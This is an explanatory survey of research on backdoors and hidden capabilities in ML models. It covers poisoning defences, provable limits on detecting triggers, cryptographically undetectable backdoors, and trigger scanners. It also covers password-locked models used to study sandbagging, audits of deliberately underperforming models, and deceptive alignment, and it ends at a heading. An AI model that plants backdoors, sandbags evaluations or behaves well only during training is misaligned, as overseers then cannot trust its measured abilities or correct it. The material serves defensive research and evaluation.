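The defender uses adversarial training, which requires the classifier to give the right answer even after the worst allowed change to each input. In the spam example, adding the mark is one of the allowed changes. The filter must then reject marked spam to fit the clean spam emails and accept it to fit the poisoned ones. No classifier can do both, so if there is enough poison, the training error stays high and the defender can reject the dataset. If the error is low, the resulting classifier resists the trigger.

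The proof assumes that the defender knows which changes leave the correct answer the same, and that the attacker's trigger is one of them. It also assumes that the defender can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, which can take an impractical amount of computation. Finally, a version of the VC dimension that accounts for the allowed changes must be finite, and there must be enough clean data relative to it.

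Under similar assumptions, removing the poison and learning to resist it are nearly the same problem. A defender who can filter out enough poisoned examples can train a resistant classifier on the rest, if at most a third of the data was poisoned. Conversely, a defender who can train resistant classifiers can filter the data by splitting it in half, training a classifier on each half, and deleting from each half the examples that the other half's classifier gets wrong. The proof for this direction requires that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and that the training method tolerates twice the poisoned share.

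Manoj and Blum tried adversarial training on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The attack was meant to make the network classify any digit with a small mark as a zero.

| Poisoned share of training data | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Worst-case training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
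| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% |

With ordinary training, the backdoor always worked, and the network misread only 1 to 2% of normal test digits, so nothing looked wrong. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the backdoor, and the rising training error was a warning sign. But the adversarially trained network had a somewhat higher error on normal test digits, ranging from 2% without poison to 6% at the highest dose.

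Most of these conditions are missing for large language models. Manoj and Blum note that their guarantee doesn't automatically extend to deep networks, because VC dimension doesn't explain why such networks do well on new data. Nobody can list every change to a prompt that should leave the answer the same, and the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment were an ordinary part of the request. The warning signal would also be much weaker, because the smallest poisoned share in the digit experiment, 5%, is about 30,000 times the share that was enough to plant a gibberish-producing backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

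## What model capacity implies for detecting a trigger

Testers who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to block inputs that look like triggers as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model's capacity, measured by the VC dimension from the first section, limits how well such blocking can work.

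### The detection game

The game has an attacker and a defender. Both know the class $F$ of yes/no functions that the model could be, and the attacker also knows the defender's method.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from $F$.
2. The trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $F$. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, $f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
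4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must accept or reject that one input.

The defender has a full description of the function and can run it on any number of random ordinary inputs, but has no clean copy to compare it with. A defender who guesses at random will be right half the time.

### Why the trigger has to be random

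If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on a single rare input and call either one the original. Nothing about the functions would show which one has the backdoor, so the defender could only guess.

The order of the moves matters too. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely, and each function in the class returns yes for exactly one of them. This class has a VC dimension of 1. The attacker first picks the function that returns yes for 17, and then the trigger turns out to be 503. The backdoored function must return yes for 503. The defender can almost always win by rejecting any input that gets a yes, because the original function returns yes for only one ordinary input in a million.

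Now suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function. They can choose the function that answers yes to 503 as the original, and one that answers yes to another random number, such as 88, as the backdoored version. In both cases, the defender gets a function that answers yes to a random number, and an unrelated input that almost certainly gets a no. The defender can't do better than chance, even though the class of functions has a VC dimension of only 1.

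### Predicting the original answer and taking a vote

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of $F$. With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning, $P$, satisfies

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\ 1-15\,d\varepsilon\bigr)\ \leq\ P\ \leq\ \max\bigl(\tfrac12,\ 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\bigr).$$

As $d$ grows, detection therefore succeeds with confidence tending to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$.

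The defender predicts what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. To do this, the defender draws $m-1$ ordinary inputs, labels them with the function it was given and runs a learning algorithm on these examples. An algorithm from 1994 makes such predictions with an average error rate of at most $d/m$. If the prediction differs from the given function's answer, the defender records a vote to reject. The defender repeats this with new samples and follows the majority.

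A sample can spoil a vote if it includes an input on which the backdoor changed the answer. Keeping $m$ close to $1/(5\varepsilon)$ limits the chance of this to one in five. The samples are independent, so with enough votes it is very unlikely that a quarter or more of them will be spoiled in this way.

A prediction can also be wrong when all the labels are right. Adding more votes doesn't fix this, because every vote may be wrong on the same unusual input. But if the average rate of such errors is $d/m$, they can affect a quarter or more of the votes on at most a fraction $4d/m$ of inputs. On all other inputs, the two kinds of error together almost never reach half the votes, so the majority is almost always right. This step assumes the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input on which many votes are wrong.

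When the function is unaltered, the method fails on at most a fraction $2d/m$ of inputs. Averaging the two cases gives a failure rate of about $3d/m$, which is less than $15d\varepsilon$.

The upper limit on $P$ follows from the definition of VC dimension. $F$ can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way. The attacker concentrates the ordinary inputs on this set and labels them at random. Changing the trigger's label gives another function in $F$ whose labels look just as random, so the defender cannot tell that the label was changed. The attacker can do this whenever the trigger makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.

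### A VC dimension of 10 billion

A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, where the theorem originated. A VC dimension of $10^{10}$ therefore corresponds to a network with roughly 10 billion parameters.

| Largest share of inputs the attacker may change | Best method wins at least | No method can guarantee more than |
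|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits in the model's file, so file size alone is enough to give a guarantee. For 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the limit is 28 billion. The defender can win at least 99% of the time if the backdoor changes the model's output on no more than one in 42 trillion ordinary inputs. At 16 bits per parameter, the figure is one in 168 trillion.

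This result is the clearest case in which a model's capacity gives a safety bound. The bound limits how often a defender with unlimited computing time will misjudge one input, provided the trigger is random and the backdoored model belongs to the same class. It doesn't limit how many backdoors a model can have or how much harm they can do.

A small backdoor is hard to detect by subtracting explained bits from total capacity, but in this game a backdoor is easier to detect when it changes fewer answers. The attacker must choose a function that matches a normal one on almost every input, so the defender can learn the normal answers from samples.

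### Defenders with limited time

In practice, the defender can't use this method on a large model. In the last row of the table, each vote needs about 2 trillion labelled inputs, and the proof requires hundreds of votes or more. The prediction algorithm also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm for the votes, so the class is efficiently defendable.

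For some classes, detection is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits. Fewer than one ordinary input in 100,000 reaches any particular leaf that deep, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

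To see why this catches a trigger, suppose the original tree and the backdoored tree each read at most 16 bits of the trigger before answering. The two trees then disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. Those paths fix at most 32 bits, so the trees disagree on at least one input in $2^{32}$, or about one in 4.3 billion. If the attacker may change only one input in 10 billion, at least one path must be longer than 16 bits. The original tree's path is rarely that long for a random trigger, so the long path that reveals the trigger is almost always in the backdoored tree.

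This defence takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it is based on how the function computed its answer. They would like similar defences for richer classes of functions. One obvious extension, checking a formula's logic gates for unusual combinations of inputs, fails on a backdoored formula that Thomas Read found, in which every combination at every gate is common.

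Christiano and colleagues show that, under two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a general logic circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and no polynomial-time defender can detect the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), and that programs can be obfuscated so well that no efficient method can distinguish two with the same behaviour. The result holds for circuits whose size is polynomial in the input length, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

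The limited capacity of such circuits doesn't help an efficient defender. With 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, changing one answer makes $\varepsilon$ about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If the VC dimension is $10^{10}$, a defender with unlimited time would fail with probability at most about $10^{-19}$. But the result is about a worst case built on purpose, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything so hard to analyse.

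### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Checking a model without a suspicious input can be even harder. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can distinguish such a model from an honestly trained one for some simple kinds of network, even with all the weights and training data. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that for a class of deep networks, inspecting the weights can't reliably reveal a backdoor even with unlimited computation.

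These results don't rule out defences that act on each input. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combining the answers, which can cancel an attacker's small change. But the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove a related result about inputs designed to fool a model that has no backdoor. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, they show that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model published in advance.

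### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose $n$ is 100 and the user needs 48 + 75. Instead of asking for this sum, the user picks a random number, such as 31, and has the program compute 48 + 31 = 79, then 75 − 31 = 44, and finally 79 + 44, which is 23 modulo 100. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. Corrupting the program's answer to 48 + 75 doesn't help an attacker, because the user almost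 never asks for that sum.

The method works only if the right answer to one question follows from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes/no functions, such as shallow decision trees. These versions need only the model's answers, not its weights. The proofs don't extend to language models because no comparable rule connects the right answer to an arbitrary prompt with the right answers to other, randomly chosen prompts.

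### Backdoors planted only through labels

An attacker who can only add poisoned training data has less control than one who writes the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an attacker can't plant a rule that is easy to install but hard for a defender to reconstruct.

A rule decides which inputs are triggers. It may be as simple as whether one word is present, or it may cover so many inputs that a defender can't block them one at a time. In Kaneko's setting, the rule affects training only through the labels, which mark the examples that should produce the bad behaviour.

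Suppose training on $m$ labelled examples installs a backdoor that responds to 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs. Anyone who can run the model can then use it to detect triggers by checking whether the backdoor responds. This detector misses 5% of triggers and wrongly flags 2% of other inputs. A defender who has $m$ labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and expect a similarly accurate detector.

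Training on poisoned labels can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Manoj and Blum showed the conditions under which a classifier has enough spare capacity for a backdoor, and Kaneko showed that the backdoor's rule must also be learnable.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 modulo 1,024.

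The attacker fine-tuned a model to give a fixed response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The table shows each side's accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 trigger examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
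|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten trigger examples, both sides were close to chance even on the easy rule, and both improved as the number of examples grew. On the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82 to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. They had room to memorize many of the labels, but memorizing them didn't give the attacker a working backdoor.

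Kaneko also tested rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples, but each number tested was about three times the one before, so the experiment could have missed a threefold difference. On three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, the attacker's accuracy averaged 79 to 90% and the defender's 80 to 88%.

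### Where a defender could get trigger examples

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko states this assumption and suggests that the examples could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. For a simple backdoor, such examples would largely reveal the trigger. A defender who had found the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier experiment could easily spot the phrase they shared without the theorem.

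In part of the experiment with required strings, the defender had to find likely triggers by searching the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs missed the 95% accuracy target even with 10,000 examples.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on and can be made to output them, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 outputs from a model, searches them for recurring strings and tests whether any of these strings changes the model's behaviour in a characteristic way. It can be run without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, although its final check was designed for the two kinds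 of behaviour the team tested.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. An approximate trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of the real trigger activated it about half the time.

The memorized examples still take up too little capacity to notice in a measurement of the total, but they make the backdoor easier to find by other means.

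Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers. They acknowledge that triggers can also vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger. They planted their own backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a model's original training data would leak as readily.

### What each theorem lets the attacker control

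The theorems reach different conclusions partly because they give the attacker different powers.

| Theorem | What the attacker controls | Where the trigger comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Ordinary inputs, original function and backdoored function | Random draw after the original function is fixed | Detection is possible with unlimited time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$ |
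| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | The training process | Attacker slightly changes any input | No efficient inspection finds the backdoor in some models |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The finished model | Attacker chooses any input | Removal is possible for some simple tasks |
| Kaneko | Poisoned examples, with labels set by a secret rule | Any input that fits the rule | A defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct the rule |

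The detection game and the removal method make nearly opposite assumptions. In the game, the attacker controls what counts as ordinary data but not which input becomes the trigger. With the removal method, the attacker can choose the trigger, but the correct answers must follow a simple pattern that the attacker can't change. The removal method also has an easier goal, which is to produce answers that are accurate on average and don't depend on any backdoor. The defender in the game must determine whether the original model would have given the same answer.

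Kaneko's theorem is the closest match to the case of an attacker who plants documents on the web. It doesn't cover an attacker who uploads a finished model, because the attacker can then change the weights directly.

Christiano and colleagues were partly interested in deceptive alignment, which involves no human attacker. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that it can behave uncooperatively later, and the trigger is whatever leads the model to conclude that training is over. ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ would probably be small in this case, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training and be corrected. But ARC doubts that the voting method would work, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning instead of a random draw, and the new models trained for the vote might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

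ARC sees more promise in mechanistic defences and in information about how a model was trained. Even where the negative result for circuits applies, a defender with the attacker's secret key could detect the trigger easily. Developers have no such key for deceptive alignment, but they can observe the entire training process.

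## Recovering abilities locked behind a password

A password-locked model performs a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to test elicitation, which means any attempt to bring out a model's full ability. As with the models trained to keep a secret, the researchers know what is hidden. They can measure the full ability by supplying the password, then check how much of it testers recover without the password.

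The password locks stand in for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A developer might train a model to do this, or a model might do it for reasons of its own.

### Four tasks with a known ceiling

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
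| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize.

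A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning brought the models close to their performance with the password on code and mathematics. It left them well short on explaining errors, probably because the demonstrations were worse than the answers the model gave with the password. Demonstrations from the researchers' strongest model largely closed that gap.

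A lock added to a finished model might be unusually shallow, so the researchers also trained small models (18 million parameters) with the lock from the start. Unlocking these still took few demonstrations, though two to four times as many as when the lock was added later.

### Unlocking one subject unlocks others

Testers may have good demonstrations for only some of the subjects they care about. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra, and tested them on the others. Performance usually recovered as much as when the demonstrations covered every area, though results varied between subjects on MMLU. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other.

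This worked even when each area had its own password. If the model had a separate switch for each subject, algebra demonstrations should have left geometry locked. The researchers suggest that "give the correct answer" is a more prominent concept in the model than "give the correct answer in biology", so fine-tuning changes the general behaviour. The lock also spread to subjects the researchers had left out when they installed it. However, the models with several passwords did better without a password and worse with one, so their locks were weaker and may have been easier to undo.

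Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found something like a shared switch in the hidden states. They used the average difference between a model's locked and unlocked states as a direction and measured a state's position along it with a single number. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, this number was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As they moved the number from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for about half the distance and then rose steeply. Setting the number to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. Setting it to the unlocked value in a few layers recovered 94 to 101% across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters.

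A direction found with school science questions also unlocked answers on a test of hazardous knowledge. But models that learned to underperform in different ways had different directions, so no single direction works for all of them. The method also needs examples of the model answering honestly, which in these tests came from supplying the password, so it is more useful for studying how a known lock works than for finding one in an unfamiliar model.

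### When nobody can write a good demonstration

Good demonstrations may not exist if a model is better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by using answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers note that this weakens an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

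Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognize good answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round and trained on the best 64 attempts, for 50 rounds. This training recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors. It worked less well on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at it that there were few right answers to reward. The method failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

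Fifty rounds produce 32,000 attempts. If a locked model gives a right answer once in a million attempts, the chance of getting even one right answer is about 3%. Reinforcement learning may therefore have no right answers to strengthen, even when the ability is fully present in the weights.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in reasoning models with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning failed to recover abilities from strongly locked models, but fine-tuning on good examples recovered them within about 10 to 100 steps. For the coding task, a smaller model wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only the high-quality ones. Examples from a weaker model can therefore be enough if someone can check them, but only for problems that the weaker model sometimes solves.

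In a post about the 2024 results, Roger and Greenblatt explain why models that sandbag for their own reasons could be harder to unlock. Password-locked models have trained on examples of the good behaviour, whereas a scheming model might have to work it out, and might also influence what it learns from fine-tuning. But more capable models usually need fewer examples. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that a company trying to hide its model's abilities could probably rig the fine-tuning test.

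### An audit with hidden underperformers

Recovering an ability from a model known to be locked is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model is holding back. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify which ones were underperforming.

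Two of the models were underperforming, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. Two of the three harmless models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The third was a small model padded to look larger.

In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours studying the models but were not allowed to train them. They classified one of the five correctly, suspected all three harmless models, and judged only Cedar fit for deployment. With 80 more hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly, including Cedar. The table also includes results obtained after the game, when the auditors knew which models were which.

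| Approach | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Frequent |
| Changing the prompt | Little improvement | 8-point gain | Some harmless models improved more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Raised scores on many tasks | No useful signal | Double negatives set them off |
| Adding noise to the weights | Inconsistent gains | Inconsistent gains | Unlocked versions sometimes improved too |
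| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Full recovery | 35-point gain | 10-point gain in one harmless model, more on tic-tac-toe |
| Training on one correct answer to another task | Large gains on most tasks | Almost no gain | 10-point gain in the auditors' reference model |

The noise test comes from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Random changes to the weights normally make a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted a lock. In the AISI study, the best accuracy with noise was on average 9% above normal on tasks where the model was underperforming and 4% above normal where it wasn't. That difference is too small and inconsistent to tell whether a model is underperforming.

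Training on one correct answer was the best method, but the gain didn't show how much a model had been hiding. Oak improved by 35 points on the hacking exercises after this training, but by only 13 when given its password. The auditors ran out of time to try the training on Oak during the game.

Unlocking spread between subjects in the 2024 experiments, but the results with Oak show that it doesn't always. The 2024 model was locked in every subject, so training it on correct answers in any subject worked against the lock. Oak already performed normally on most tasks, so training it on correct answers to those tasks did little to change how it handled hacking exercises. Testers therefore need demonstrations of the specific ability they are worried about, and those may be the hardest to get.

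Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks in question to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. Training a model that wasn't sandbagging does no harm if the goal is only to measure its best performance.

AISI separately checked its past test runs, which covered many models and tasks, and found no evidence of sandbagging. But it looked for overt signs, and the auditors could find none in Cedar's transcripts.

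### No method opens every lock

Later results also cast doubt on fine-tuning as a standard test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared recovery methods on two versions of Mistral, the base model and one trained to follow instructions. Each had either an ordinary password lock or a "circuit-broken" one, which adds training that disrupts the model's internal states when the password is absent. The table gives accuracy in percent after each recovery attempt.

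| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
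| Editing attention heads (the paper's method) | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the ordinary locks, five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, the opposite of what Greenblatt and colleagues' work suggests. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. But on the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did about twice as well as the five examples. A tester who tried only one of these methods could badly underestimate one of the models.

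*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports a similar divide between circuit-broken locks and other locks. Correcting the hidden state along one direction in a single layer failed in all 15 runs with circuit-broken locks, but recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs with other locks, with a median recovery of 96%. Replaying the internal state that the password produces did open the circuit-broken locks, but the tester again needs to have that state to copy.

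### How much space a lock takes up

The locked and unlocked versions of a model have the same number of parameters, so any bound on total capacity is the same for both. Both versions have the ability in their weights, and the lock only changes how much effort it takes to elicit it.

The effort needed to recover the same stored ability varies enormously with what a person knows and can do. Someone with the password needs one prompt, but someone guessing a password of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would face $10^{25}$ possibilities. A tester who can train the model may need only one good demonstration, while one who can only grade answers may fail after tens of thousands of attempts.

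The lock itself must take up some capacity, since the model has to recognize the password and hold two ways of answering, but researchers who install a lock can limit its size. Tan, Le and Williams-King trained their ordinary password locks as small adapters. Judging by the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, its adapter has at most about 14 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model. Like a backdoor, an adapter of that size is small compared with the likely error in measuring the whole model's capacity.

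The lock probably needs far less than the whole adapter. Tan, Le and Williams-King found that the internal state produced by a wrong password unlocked their models as well as the one produced by the right password. Those models had evidently stored a looser rule about what a password looks like rather than the exact password.

An outside tester usually can't make even this rough estimate, because it requires the original model for comparison. And a difference between the two files would show only that someone had trained the model further. In the AISI study, the harmless models with distracting habits had been fine-tuned too.

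Testers also can't judge the size of a lock from the performance a model loses elsewhere. Oak scored 8 points below its original model on one group of reasoning tasks, with or without the password. But two of the harmless models lost about 10 points on the hacking exercises after fine-tuning unrelated to a lock.

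## Improving mathematical reasoning by training 13 parameters

Researchers installed those locks on purpose, but a small change can also bring out abilities that nobody tried to hide. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, and raised its score on a test of school mathematics to about 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

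If 208 bits are enough to bring out an ability, nearly everything the ability needs must already be in the weights. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the model's published scores from before training differ.

### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. Fine-tuning a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns means adjusting 16 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

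$$W' = W + AB$$

If $A$ has a single column of 4,000 numbers and $B$ has a single row of 4,000, their product fills the whole table, but training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. The number of columns in $A$ is called the rank. Even at rank 1, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 3 million numbers, because the model has many matrices.

A later method, LoRA-XS, uses the structure of $W$ itself. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size. LoRA-XS stores the $r$ largest in three fixed matrices, $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and trains only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that recombines them:

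$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top$$

This still takes at least one number per matrix. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, so it needs at least 560 numbers.

Morris and colleagues go further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It updates $W$ by the same formula, but instead of training every entry of $R$, it builds $R$ from fixed random matrices:

$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

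Each $P_i$ is a fixed $r \times r$ matrix of random numbers. Training sets only the $u$ coefficients $v_i$, which determine how much of each random matrix to add. Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so a single number can change every layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 of these weight matrices, so if each group of up to 16 shares one number, there are 13 numbers to train.

The random matrices contain far more digits than the coefficients, but a random number generator produced the matrices without using any mathematics problems. The coefficients therefore have to hold whatever the model learns in training. The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates, which could add at most 3 bits.

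### Results from two starting points

The main result comes from reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with 7,500 training questions. The model made four attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded those that reached the right final answer. According to the paper's text, accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 percentage points.

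In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six sets of questions. The results table gives a starting score of 88.2% on GSM8K for what it labels as the same model.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
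| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

MATH500 and AIME consist of competition problems. AIME has 30 questions, so the starting score of 3.3% is one right answer. A score of 16.0% isn't possible in one run, so it must be an average over several runs.

According to this table, training 13 numbers produced 66% of the average gain from training the whole model. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, training 16 numbers produced only 29%. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of full training's performance. Morris and colleagues expect that training a handful of numbers may be enough to adapt models with trillions of parameters to many tasks. Their evidence is limited to mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance.

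### One bit per attempt

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions token by token, did much worse with such small updates. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit per attempt. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the rewards carry at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes. The actual amount is smaller because the rewards are partly predictable. If a model is right 76% of the time, each reward carries 0.80 bits, and at 91% it carries 0.44.

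A worked solution contains much more information, but a lot of it is about wording. The solution alone doesn't indicate which details matter, so supervised training makes the model learn all of them. In reinforcement learning, details that don't affect the answer vary between attempts without changing the reward, so their influence on training tends to cancel out.

This is a hypothesis, and the comparison changes both the training method and the training data. The supervised model learned from existing solutions, while the other learned from its own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might work differently.

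In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found evidence that the second difference matters. They first trained a "teacher" with a large adapter. They then trained a "student" with a tiny adapter, using the teacher's feedback on every token of the student's own attempts. This feedback contains far more than one bit per attempt, yet the students earned 10% higher rewards on mathematics than tiny adapters trained directly by reinforcement learning. A small update can therefore work without a sparse reward.

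### What 208 bits cannot contain

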